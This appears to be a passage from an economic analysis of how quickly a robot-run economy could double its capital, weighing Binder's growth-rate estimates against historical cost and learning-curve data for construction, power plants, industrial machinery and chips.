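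The 2017 tables also predate the AI boom. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reported in June 2026 that the boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. The column of present-day shares is therefore out of date for data centres and the goods they use. This should affect the growth rates less, because Binder adds the capital for AI separately.

Output shares in dollars depend on prices, which would change a great deal in an automated economy. Wages make up much of the price of a building today, so construction would probably become cheaper relative to metals and take a smaller share of output. Measuring the same physical quantities at different prices does not change the growth rate. In the small example, doubling the price of a robot without changing what it takes to make one would roughly double robots' share of output and leave growth at 0.80 (own calculation). The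 7% share of copying costs would not change either, because it is calculated from growth rates.

A bigger weakness is that the tables have 398 industries, but the official figures for capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry gets its group's average. That average can hide an industry that needs far more capital than the rest of its group, as chip factories may well do. Replying to online readers as djbinder, Binder doubted that chip factories would hold back growth, since chips are a small part of the capital needed and, as with mines, the economy can offset long building times by starting more projects at once. But Binder had not looked at chips in detail and conceded that a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck.

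The cost of computing is uncertain too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion operations a second, but the estimate it draws on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Raising the cost tenfold tests only part of that range. In the same discussion, djbinder agreed that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, but did not expect them to last, because the cost of running AI models keeps falling. That argument is reasonable for computing, which has a long record of rapid cost declines, but it would be much weaker for buildings.

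Wear is less of a concern. In the official figures, a machine ages at the same rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower with plants running every hour of the week.

To see whether the result was specific to the United States, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data and 45 broad industries. The rate ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. These rates give doubling times of between one year and a little under two. Ireland and the United Kingdom had higher rates, at 1.14 and 0.92, but Binder set them aside because multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn with factories elsewhere, and the British capital figures appear to be faulty.

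The other 16 countries average 0.54. The US rate is 11% lower in the coarser tables than in the detailed ones, so the average might be closer to 0.6 with better data. Rich countries use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing. The check covers only the case where labour is free, so it supports the overall growth rate but provides no separate evidence on how much robots would cost in each country.

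All these rates are maxima. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the interview on an online forum remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That fairly describes what a von Neumann growth rate can establish. Whether anyone would choose to grow that fast depends first of all on how much of the output people want to consume.

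### The effect of consumption

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that the shortage of workers explains much of this. In an automated economy the same investment would pay off within a year or two, so owners would have a strong reason to reinvest more.

If the economy reinvested half of its output, Binder calculates, it would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to consumers. Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output that goes into new capital. At the emergency rate of 0.79, growing 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, would take about a third of output, after replacing what wears out (own calculation). *The AI Industrial Explosion* lowers the maximum rate to 0.59 after allowing for costlier mining and energy and for construction time, which raises the required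 share to about 44%. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, so measured GDP growth could differ from these rates.

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much a society would choose to save, the Ramsey model. It balances consumption now against greater consumption later:

g = (g_max − ρ)/η

Here g_max is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is small, people save about 1/η of output. Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2, which implies that people save between half and nearly all of output. A survey of more than 200 economists found an average η of 1.35, which implies a saving rate of about 74%.

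Binder's illustration lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. These figures correspond to an η of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10% (own calculation). Such a high discount rate might make sense if people feared that war or some other catastrophe would stop them from ever enjoying their savings. But these estimates of η come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it is hard to know whether people would behave the same way if waiting a year nearly doubled what they could have.

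Competition might also push saving higher than a single planner would choose. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its rival would find that gap hard to ignore, though it might prefer to negotiate a limit on reinvestment.

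Consumption lengthens every doubling by roughly the same proportion, so it has little effect on robots' share of the cost of growth. But producers gain experience more slowly, so learning takes longer in calendar time. At emergency use, three doublings take a little over two and a half years if all output is reinvested, and five years if people consume half of it.

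## Have buildings, power plants and grids become cheaper with experience?

Construction is the largest industry in the fastest-growing economy that Binder models, at nearly a fifth of output. Growth could speed up a lot if buildings and power plants got cheaper as fast as solar panels have, but the record gives little reason to expect that. American buildings cost more, relative to other goods, than they did in 1950, and a house takes about as many hours of work per square foot as it did in the 1960s. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive as utilities built more of them.

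### Construction costs and inflation

In *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025), the infrastructure researcher Brian Potter compares several American construction cost indexes with consumer prices and with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. All of the construction indexes have risen faster than both since 1950. Potter finds that construction costs have almost always risen at least as fast as inflation since about 1900, when the data begin.

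Most of these indexes could not show learning even if it happened. The economist Paul Pieper explains that most structures are one of a kind, so statisticians cannot price the same model year after year, as they can with cars, and usually price the inputs instead. An index from the trade magazine *Engineering News-Record*, for example, tracks the cost of 200 hours of labour and fixed quantities of steel, cement and timber. It would not change if builders learned to put up the same warehouse with half the labour.

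A few indexes track the price of finished buildings, including the Census Bureau's index for single-family houses. According to Potter, they generally rise in step with the indexes of labour and material prices. This is some evidence against learning, because builders who needed fewer inputs each year could raise their own prices more slowly than input prices rose.

*Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) reports that American factory buildings became 74% more expensive relative to the GDP deflator between 1970 and 2020, electric power structures 72% and warehouses 87%. Equipment became 70% cheaper over the same period, largely because of computers and communications gear.

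The figures for factories and power structures are less independent than they look. Until 1997, official statisticians used one price index for all non-residential construction, which averaged the single-family house index and an index from the Turner construction company (Garcia and Molloy, 2023, *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*). For more than half of the fifty years, the factory price figures therefore partly reflect house prices.

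The relative price of a building can also rise without the building taking more resources to make. According to official estimates quoted by Choi and Lee, construction productivity fell by 0.55% a year from 1987 to 2024, while productivity in private business as a whole rose by 0.89% a year. If prices follow productivity, construction would have become about 70% more expensive relative to everything else over the period, with roughly three-fifths of the increase coming from progress in other industries (own calculation). The doubling time of a self-replicating economy depends on how long existing capital must work to produce new capital, and only the other two-fifths, which comes from construction's own falling productivity, counts as an increase in that working time.

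### Output per worker

The average American construction worker produced about as much in 2023 as in 1948, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, while output per worker in the whole economy more than tripled. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, find that construction productivity grew steadily until the late 1960s and then began a long decline. By 2020, value added per worker was about 40% lower than in 1970. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than elsewhere, so a lack of investment does not explain the decline.

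The whole measured decline in construction productivity depends on the price index used. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing construction spending by an index of construction prices, which since 1970 has risen by 2.1 percentage points a year more than the GDP deflator. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the GDP deflator instead, construction productivity grows nearly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. They don't recommend making this substitution, because construction prices may really have risen faster, but the result shows that an error in the construction index could create the appearance of a decline where there was none.

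They therefore also counted houses, and found that homes completed per employee fell by about 1% a year after 1990. But new houses have become larger, and the floor area of single-family homes built per employee rose by about 0.5% a year. According to Potter, 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour to build in 1962, 82 in 1969 and about 86.5 in recent estimates.

Houses have also improved in ways that floor area does not capture. Garcia and Molloy estimated how far these improvements could have distorted the price index for single-family houses. They found almost no distortion when they priced an identical house using builders' cost manuals. Using ratings by residents and tax assessors, they found at most 0.6 percentage points a year, even assuming that all homes built in the 1980s were low quality and all those built in the 2010s were high quality. A statistical method put the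 upper bound for unmeasured features at 0.8 points a year. For construction as a whole, they conclude that the distortion is at most 0.5 points a year, which is enough to turn the measured decline in productivity into stagnation but not into healthy growth.

Studies of individual construction tasks disagree. Goodrum, Haas and Glover (cited in Garcia and Molloy) compared the labour needed for 200 tasks in 1976 and 1998 and found that productivity rose by 31% on average. Potter compared 40 tasks between 1954 and 2003 and found no average gain.

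### From yearly change to learning rates

All these figures describe change per year, not per doubling of cumulative production. The difference is large in construction because experience doubles slowly. Potter notes in *Where are my damn learning curves?* that the United States had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built over 100 million since. That is about 1.7 doublings in some seventy years, or one every 42 years. With a learning rate of 10%, the cost of a house should have fallen by about a sixth over that time, and with 15% by about a quarter.

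The next table converts the yearly changes using the 42-year figure (own calculation). The conversion assumes that housing is representative of all construction and that experience caused the whole change.

| Measure | Productivity change per year | Implied change in inputs per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Official construction productivity, 1987–2024 | −0.55% | +26% |
| The same, with the largest correction for quality | −0.05% | +2% |
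| Labour per 100 square feet of housing, 1962 to recent years | about 0 | +1% |
| Floor area of single-family homes per employee, 1990–2020 | +0.5% | −19% |
| Labour in 200 construction tasks, 1976–98 | +1.2% | −40% |

A change of half a percentage point a year, about the size of the largest quality correction, shifts the implied learning rate by more than twenty percentage points. The data therefore can't support the claim that buildings have a learning rate of exactly zero. But both measures that show substantial learning cover only labour, which robots would make cheap in any case.

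Construction has not always stagnated. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) extended the count of homes built per construction worker back to 1900. It hardly changed until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. During the boom it often grew faster than the number of cars produced per car worker. D'Amico and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in building prevents productivity growth, and the boom lasted long enough, at thirty-five years, to make that convincing. Homes per worker is a crude measure, though, because it also rises when builders use more machinery or simpler designs.

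Construction has performed poorly outside the United States too. In the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had data, construction workers' productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6% for all workers. Construction productivity fell in 16 of those countries.

### Factories, roads and grids

Robot factories need industrial halls more than houses, and the official productivity figures look far better for industrial building. Labour productivity there rose by 5.3% a year from 2006 to 2016, according to *BLS study touts construction productivity*, the trade association IIBEC's summary of government research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports further gains of 45.7% in 2023 and 16% in 2024.

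These figures can't establish that factories take less work to build than they used to, because they leave out subcontractors, who supply 84.9% of the hours worked on industrial buildings. Over 2023 and 2024, output rose by about 74% while the hours of the builders' own employees rose by about 3% (own calculation). It is much more likely that subcontractors did most of the extra work than that builders became 70% more efficient in two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that productivity growth is typically lower, often by a wide margin, when it includes subcontractors' hours. Measured productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle.

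The real cost of a mile of American highway tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to research that D'Amico and colleagues cite.

Price statistics for electricity grids separate equipment from structures. Transmission equipment, such as transformers and switchgear, became 24% cheaper in real terms between 1970 and 2020 in Choi and Lee's data, or about half a per cent a year. The 72% rise for electric power structures covers power stations as well as lines, so the trend for lines alone could be different. The figure is also less reliable because of the shared price index used before 1997. At most, one can conclude that the factory-made parts of a grid have slowly become cheaper, while there is no sign that the work on site has.

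### Learning within a project

Workers who repeat a task on one site seem to get faster. A 1965 United Nations report, which Potter describes in *Where are my damn learning curves?*, collected time and cost studies from a dozen countries on repetitive work, such as identical floors or rows of identical buildings. Most showed a learning curve. In a series of identical apartment blocks, later floors and later blocks went up faster than earlier ones.

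The gains are easily lost. Work on each new block in that series began a little slower than it had ended on the previous one. On another site, a one-week Easter break set productivity back. Most projects bring together a new team on a new site with a new design, so Potter argues that builders learn but keep having to start over. This would explain why learning curves appear within projects but not across the industry.

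In *Construction Learning Curves*, the civil engineer Randolph Thomas (2009) doubts that much of the productivity gain during construction projects comes from learning. Thomas examined up to 14 curves from actual projects. In most cases, productivity started low because something had disrupted the work, and it recovered once the disruption ended. In Thomas's view, true learning needs a fairly complex operation, repeated units and a stable working environment, and most sites lack at least one of these.

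Engineers often make the problem worse by plotting cumulative averages. Suppose late deliveries double the labour on the first floor to 200 hours, and every later floor takes 100. The average per floor falls from 200 hours after one floor to 150 after two, 125 after four and 112.5 after eight, which looks like an experience curve even though the crew has learned nothing (own example). Contractors have a motive to draw such curves, because they use them to claim damages when a client interrupts the work.

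Thomas's explanation fits a single bad start better than the apartment blocks, where improvement continued from one building to the next. Even if all the apparent learning is real, it has produced little improvement across the industry. A self-replicating economy might do better by building the same factory thousands of times with the same robots, but no construction firm yet has a record of repetition on that scale.

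### Power plants

The cost record for power plants, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity, is longer than the one for factory halls. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, first fitted an ordinary experience curve to each type of plant, and then separated the effect of building more units from that of building larger ones. In the table, a minus sign means that costs rose.

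| Type of plant | Fall in cost per doubling of total capacity | Fall per doubling of the number of units, at constant size | Fall per doubling of unit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, before 1967 | 21.1% | −11.7% | 42.6% |
| Nuclear, after 1967 | −14.7% | −17.3% | 0% |
| Coal | 7.6% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| Gas, open cycle | 6.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Onshore wind | 8.9% | 4.7% | 13.5% |
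| Offshore wind | −6.8% | −27.5% | 47.5% |

The cost of early reactors fell by a fifth with each doubling of experience. In the estimates that separate the effects of reactor size, reactors per site and repetition, the whole fall came from building larger reactors and putting more of them on one site. Repetition was associated with rising costs even then. These effects are hard to tell apart because there were few reactors before 1967 and their size kept growing. Potter, who dates the end of the improvement to the early 1970s, also credits larger plants and new technology.

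After 1967, building larger reactors no longer reduced costs, and costs rose by about 15% with each doubling of capacity. The separate estimate for the number of reactors built is a 17% rise per doubling, although the paper's discussion gives 23% in one place. At 15%, ten doublings would make a reactor about four times as expensive (own calculation). Pratama and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter safety requirements, which made the plants more complex. They do not conclude that costs must keep rising, and one of their projections assumes a learning rate of zero.

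Offshore wind farms became more expensive because developers used up the shallow sites near the coast and moved into deeper water, which raised costs by more than any learning reduced them. Larger turbines then brought costs down again. Geothermal plants also depend on good sites, and their cost nearly doubled with each doubling of capacity.

Coal plants slowly became cheaper, and would have become cheaper still if their builders had not increased their size so quickly. Pratama and colleagues estimate that this rapid increase added a penalty of 39%. Their estimates of learning rates also vary considerably with the period they choose, while their estimates of the savings from size are more stable. But a technology can gain these savings only until it reaches its largest practical size, as reactors already have.

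Solar panels could take over from these plants, but not from factory halls and foundations, which the solar industry needs too.

### What would carry over to automated building

Wages account for some of the rise in construction costs, though two of the main studies seem to disagree about how much. Goolsbee and Syverson find that pay has risen only 0.14 percentage points a year faster in construction than in the whole economy, which explains less than a tenth of the rise in construction prices relative to prices overall. Choi and Lee attribute about half of the relative rise since 1996 to falling productivity, and most of the rest to pay and purchased inputs.

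The results are compatible because Goolsbee and Syverson compare construction workers' pay with other workers' pay, while Choi and Lee compare it with prices. In most industries, pay rises faster than prices, and productivity growth covers the difference. Construction firms have to match that pay without the productivity growth, so they raise their prices.

Labour accounts for about 42% of construction revenue in Goolsbee and Syverson's figures. If robots did the work for 8% of the present wage, as Binder estimates, a building would cost almost 40% less even before materials became cheaper (own calculation). Binder already assumes that robots have replaced the workers, so the resulting growth rates include this saving. It shortens the first doubling but doesn't make later doublings any shorter than the first. Once robots have replaced the workers, about 95% of the remaining cost is materials,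 purchased services and machinery.

Whether builders have learned to use less material therefore matters more than their record with labour, and is less certain. Goolsbee and Syverson find that output per unit of purchased inputs has declined since the late 1960s, but they calculate output with the same disputed price index. Purchased inputs fell from 60.5% of construction revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9% in recent years, and the prices of those inputs rose about as fast as the GDP deflator. Using that deflator for construction output too gives a rise of about 24% in output per unit of purchased inputs over seventy years (own calculation). The true change probably lies between a decline and this very modest gain.

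Regulation may have slowed productivity growth in construction, but it might not do so during explosive growth, at least in places that want robot factories badly enough. D'Amico and colleagues argue that local land-use rules keep projects small, that small projects keep firms small, and that small firms invest little in better methods. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. They calculate that if half of this relationship is causal, American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive with the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing. Garcia and Molloy also find that productivity growth is weakest where permits take longest.

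The direct effect of regulation looks much smaller. *Productivity Growth in Construction* (Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, 2014) estimates that regulation accounts for 3.7% of construction costs and has slowed productivity growth by only 0.1% a year. The estimate relies on noisy year-to-year changes and could miss a slow effect on firm size. The larger estimates depend on comparisons between places and between firms that differ in many other ways.

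Changed standards are harder to classify. American houses now have to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes than they did in the 1960s, so framing a wall takes more metal connectors and more work. Reactors have more safety systems. An automated factory could do without windows, heating and some of the fire stairs, but it would still need to survive a storm, and its owners would have more expensive machinery to protect. They would have to pay for the extra steel and concrete that protect against storms whether or not an inspector required them.

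Differences between places show how much a society could save by copying the best existing practice. Potter notes that New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, while similar tunnelling cost $327 million a mile in Berlin and $243 million in Barcelona. Builders in New York could cut their costs by 90% if they matched Barcelona. But they could make that saving only once, and would then face the same slow learning as builders in Barcelona.

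## Have the machines that make other machines become cheaper?

Equipment makes up the other half of the non-robot capital in Binder's tables, and overall its price record looks far better than that of buildings. According to the IMF's *The Price of Capital Goods and the Threat to Investment* (2019), machinery and equipment became about 60% cheaper relative to consumption in advanced economies after 1990, and about 40% cheaper in emerging and developing ones. In the United States, though, most of the fall came from computers and communications gear. Prices of the machine tools, pumps and turbines that a self-replicating economy would use to copy itself have risen roughly as fast as consumer prices. The makers of these machines became more productive mainly by saving labour, which robots would make cheap anyway.

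### Industrial equipment without the computers

*Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices* (Gourio and Rognlie, 2020) splits the American investment price index into its components. Between 1970 and 2017, investment goods became cheaper relative to consumption by 1.04% a year. Computers contributed 0.59 percentage points, although they made up only 3.5% of investment spending. Communications equipment contributed 0.26 points and software 0.24. Without these three, investment prices did not fall relative to consumption.

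The next table shows price changes for individual kinds of equipment. The paper's detailed price figures appear to be in current dollars, although their caption calls them relative prices, so the table subtracts inflation of 3.9% a year (own calculation).

| Type of equipment | Yearly change in price relative to consumption, 1970–2017 |
|---|---|
| Computers | −16% |
| Communications equipment | −5.9% |
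| Transformers, switchgear and other electrical apparatus | −0.9% |
| Metalworking machinery | −0.2% |
| General industrial machinery | −0.2% |
| Engines and turbines | −0.1% |
| Machinery for particular industries, including chip-making | +0.1% |
| Construction machinery | +0.4% |
| Mining and oilfield machinery | +0.8% |

At these rates, electrical apparatus became about a third cheaper over the 47 years and metalworking machinery about a tenth. An error of 0.1 percentage points a year in the inflation adjustment would move each total by about 5%, so for most industrial machinery the price change is hard to tell from zero.

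A longer official series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*, tracks the price of metalworking machinery from 1929 to 2025. That price rose about twentyfold, while consumer prices rose about nineteenfold. Relative to consumer prices, the machines became about 50% more expensive between 1950 and 1980, then steadily became cheaper, by about 30% in total by 2025, which left them no cheaper than in 1950 (own calculation).

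Industrial equipment as a whole became about 19% cheaper relative to consumer prices between 1991 and 2023, based on the official index in DBnomics' *Industrial equipment* (own calculation). This is less than a third of the decline the IMF reports for all machinery and equipment in advanced economies.

The IMF also finds that international trade did more than anything else to lower the relative price of machinery. Some of that gain would not repeat, because a country can switch to cheaper foreign suppliers only once, and a world economy that is copying itself has no outside suppliers. Trade also lets producers specialise and make more of each model, which a growing automated economy could continue to do.

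Even the rapid fall in computer prices lowers the cost of replication less than it lowers today's investment price index. Most investment now replaces things that have worn out, and computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so they take a large share of investment spending but make up only 0.5% of the capital stock. In an economy growing by 80% a year, most investment would add to the stock, so the mix of capital in the stock would be a better guide to what a copy costs. Using that mix as weights, Gourio and Rognlie find that American capital became 0.2% more expensive each year relative to consumption. Nearly half of that capital is houses, which robots don't need. Without houses, equipment and non-residential structures together became cheaper by less than 0.1% a year (own calculation).

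### The cost of capacity

The doubling time depends on what machines cost per unit of yearly output, so looking only at the price per machine can miss a good deal of progress. If a lathe costs 50% more than the old model but cuts twice as many parts an hour, the capacity to cut parts has become 25% cheaper.

Statisticians try to correct for such improvements. As Gourio and Rognlie recount, the economist Robert Gordon showed that the older official indexes probably missed much of the progress in equipment. His corrections were especially large for commercial aircraft and electricity-generating equipment, where he took account of how the machines performed in use. Prices of used aircraft supported his method, because buyers paid more for the models that he estimated would earn more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since improved its indexes considerably, and Gourio and Rognlie think it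 is unclear whether the indexes are now any less accurate for investment goods than for consumer goods.

But a quality adjustment can also overstate how much machines have improved for a self-replicating economy. A machine that needs one operator instead of three earns its owner more money, so an index based on earnings treats it as cheaper. That improvement would save very little once robots operate machines for a fraction of a human wage, whereas greater speed or lower fuel use would still be valuable. None of the price series separates labor savings from these other improvements.

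A constant relative price means that machine builders' productivity grew about as fast as that of firms making consumer goods, not that machine builders learned nothing. If overall productivity rose by roughly 1% a year, the inputs needed for a metalworking machine fell by about 1.2% a year. The American stock of these machines grew by 1.5% a year, so it took about 47 years to double, during which the inputs per machine would have fallen by about 40% (own calculation). A 40% fall per doubling would be an excellent learning rate if it applied equally to every input.

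### Saving labour and saving capital

Wright's study of aeroplanes was largely about labour. The labour needed to build each aeroplane fell by about a fifth with every doubling of production, while the cost of materials fell more slowly. Many later learning curves also show falls in hours of work, or in total costs that include a large share of wages.

Labour-saving learning reduces the hours of work needed to make a product. Capital-saving learning reduces the machinery and buildings needed, and savings in materials and energy have a similar effect because they reduce the capital that suppliers need. Both kinds of learning are valuable today, when workers have to be paid wages. When machine labour is cheap, only savings in capital, materials and energy can speed up replication much.

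Suppose a machine costs $100 to make, half of it for labour and half for everything else. Each doubling of production cuts the labour needed per machine by 20% and the other inputs by 3%. At human wages, a doubling therefore lowers the cost by 11.5%. If robots do the same work for 8% of the wage, as Binder estimates, labour accounts for only $4 out of $54, and the same progress lowers the cost by 4.3%, because the labour saved is worth much less (own example).

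*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, the effectiveness of labour grew by 2.3% a year, while that of capital fell by 1.0% a year. At that rate, a unit of capital lost about half its effectiveness over the period (own calculation).

They do not conclude that machines got worse, because automating another task forces firms to spread their capital over more tasks, which lowers the measured effectiveness of capital even if each machine is better than its predecessor. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. This estimate is less certain than the overall decline, because it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they themselves call heroic.

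If this explanation is right, full automation would remove the drag, because there would be no further tasks to spread capital over. Better machines would then directly make capital more effective. This is probably the best reason to expect more capital-saving progress in the future than in the past.

The rate of improvement also differs widely between the industries studied. The effectiveness of capital rose by 9.5% a year in computer manufacturing from 1987 to 2017, and by 2.6% a year in agriculture from 1950 to 2021. In motor vehicles, it rose by only 0.1% a year from 1987 to 2017, or 3% over the thirty years. The motor vehicle figure is the most relevant to machines that make machines, because Binder models robot factories on car plants.

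### Slower replication since 1947

The same pattern appears in the free-labour von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, which has more than halved since 1947. This rate leaves out wages, robots and computing, so it depends only on the capital and materials that each industry uses.

Inflation can't explain the fall, since the growth rate does not depend on prices. Office buildings and other things that firms buy for their human staff don't explain it either, since the rate still more than halved when Binder removed them from each year's tables.

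Binder blames the machinery that replaced workers, and gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. The newer mill is the better investment at today's wages, but if labour were nearly free, the older one would be better because it needs less capital per tonne of steel.

Jones and Tonetti find that the effectiveness of capital halved, which fits this account well. Their method is quite different from Binder's, but both rely on official American capital statistics and would share any error in them.

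The older tables also have weaknesses. Binder had to use the 1963 mix of capital goods for 1947, and applied the operating hours of modern plants to every year. The economy also makes different products now. A computer-controlled machining centre can do things that no 1947 lathe could, and some of the extra capital used to produce it goes toward those added capabilities.

More importantly, the growth rate depends on both how much machinery firms chose to use and how much it took to build each machine. Machine builders could have learned a great deal while their customers bought even more machines. But another result suggests that machine builders did not save much capital in their own factories. Binder used a model to select the method that would give the fastest growth for each of 97 comparable goods, drawing on tables from five years between 1947 and 2017. For most machinery, the model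 selected the methods of 1987 over those of 2017. This comparison relies on price indexes to determine what counts as the same machine, so it is less certain than the comparisons for steel or electricity, which Binder could make in physical units.

The fall since 1947 is strong evidence that ordinary industrial progress does not automatically speed up replication. But it is weak evidence about what engineers could achieve if they tried to save capital, because high wages and low interest rates gave them little reason to try.

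### Chip factories

The price of a chip factory can be misleading, because it can rise while the factory capital needed for each transistor falls. Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, says that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If both hold for forty years and the factory processes the same area of silicon, its cost rises about a thousandfold while its output of transistors rises about a millionfold, so the factory capital per transistor falls to about a thousandth of its starting level (own calculation).

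Both rules are rough, and the cost per transistor has fallen more slowly in recent generations. But the official price index shows the same direction of change. Gourio and Rognlie report that computers of a given quality became about 3,000 times cheaper relative to consumption after 1970, while the machinery category that includes chip-making equipment became slightly more expensive. Most of the gain came from improvements in what the machines could print on a wafer. A price per machine would not reflect those improvements unless statisticians fully adjusted for them.

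Even if transistors are cheap, chip production may not be able to double every year. In the discussion of Binder's first post, one reader had long thought it plausible that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and that doubling their output every year with current technology might be difficult. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought the question deserved a proper analysis.

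Binder replied that the post was about how fast the economy could grow with today's technology once it had the right mix of capital, which is a different question from how fast it could grow from the capital that exists today. With the right mix, Binder thought chips would be too small a part of the capital to limit growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost.

The reader was not persuaded, and thought the outcome depended on whether much higher spending could make up for the difficulty of expanding a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. The reader also thought that chips might soon limit AI in practice, before energy or investment funds did. Another participant suggested distinguishing the most advanced chips from the rest. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest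 patterns, might be hard to expand quickly, while older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers.

The disagreement is about whether spending more can speed up production. Suppose that chip production can double only every two years, however much is spent, while everything else can double every year. After four years, there would be sixteen times as much other capital but only four times the yearly output of chips. Growth would have to slow to the pace of the chip industry, even if chips were only 1% of costs. But if better software halved the computing needed for each task every two years, four times as many chips would be enough (own example). Binder's reply seems to assume that an input with a small share of costs cannot hold back growth, but a slow chip industry could do so unless AI models keep becoming more efficient.

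### Shortages of turbines, transformers and memory

In 2025 and 2026, gas turbines, large transformers and memory chips were in short supply. Data centres added heavily to demand for all three, and makers could not expand their factories as quickly as orders came in. Prices were high and waits were long mostly because there were too few factories, not because the equipment had become harder to produce.

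The price of a scarce good depends on what the most eager buyers will pay, while its production cost depends on the labour, materials and capital that go into it. Only the production cost matters when calculating how long an economy takes to copy itself. When a transformer maker raises its prices because its order book is full, its profits rise, but each transformer needs no more copper or steel than before.

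Waiting times can mislead in the same way. According to Binder's longer series, a large power transformer takes about three months to build, although buyers wait years for one. If a factory can finish 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300, a new customer will wait three years. A second factory of the same size would halve the wait without changing how long each transformer takes to build (own example). Binder therefore leaves the queues for turbines, transformers and aircraft out of the growth calculations and counts only production time.

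These shortages had not made industrial equipment as a whole unusually expensive by mid-2025. The quarterly price index from DBnomics rose 23% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, slightly less than consumer prices. More than half of the index's rise came between early 2021 and the end of 2022, when most other prices were also rising quickly.

Prices also don't always reflect shortages. American war plants competed fiercely for machine tools during the Second World War, yet the official price of metalworking machinery rose only 3% between 1941 and 1945 because the government controlled prices.

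A robot boom would probably begin with shortages of this kind on a much larger scale. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machine tools and construction workers, and expects idle factories to reopen in response. In a simplified model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The second doubling is quicker because the economy by then has more factories that make generating equipment. Learning plays no part, since the model keeps production methods fixed.

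Scarcity can still last a long time if producers doubt that demand will last. Makers of gas turbines expanded around 2000, only to see orders collapse a few years later, which gives them reason to build new factories cautiously. Production costs can also rise during a shortage, for example if transformer makers have to use more expensive copper or less suitable steel. Once new factories open and the queues disappear, prices should fall back if the equipment was merely scarce. If they stay high, the equipment has probably become more expensive to make.

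## Have slowly improving industries held back growth before?

American builders and machine makers have improved slowly since the 1970s, while computers have become thousands of times cheaper. Economists have studied how such uneven progress affects overall growth, and one of the most detailed estimates is that falling productivity growth in construction alone took about one percentage point off American growth between 1950 and 1980. But throughout that time the economy also depended on human labour, which factories can't make, so the evidence is hard to apply to an economy run by robots.

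### Baumol's cost disease

If car makers double their output per worker and hairdressers do not, hairdressers' wages still have to rise, or they will leave for better-paid work. A haircut then costs more relative to a car, although it takes as long as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earn about $17 an hour, while the average wage in India is $2–3. Employers in Washington have to pay more because they compete for workers with much more productive firms, even though pouring coffee is no harder there.

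The cost disease can also slow growth. Suppose half of workers make goods and half provide services. Output per worker rises by 3% a year in goods and not at all in services, and people always want the two in the same proportion. Workers gradually move into services, because it takes fewer of them to make the goods people want. The economy grows by 1.5% a year at first but by only about 0.6% after fifty years, even though factories are still improving as fast as before (own calculation). In a passage that the foundation quotes, the economist Charles Jones concludes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

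Computers fit this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. The inputs that computers failed to replace include buildings and machinery as well as workers, so this evidence is also relevant to robots and buildings. The AI boom may since have reversed the decline.

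### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti build a model of the whole economy around this idea. Production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back the rest.

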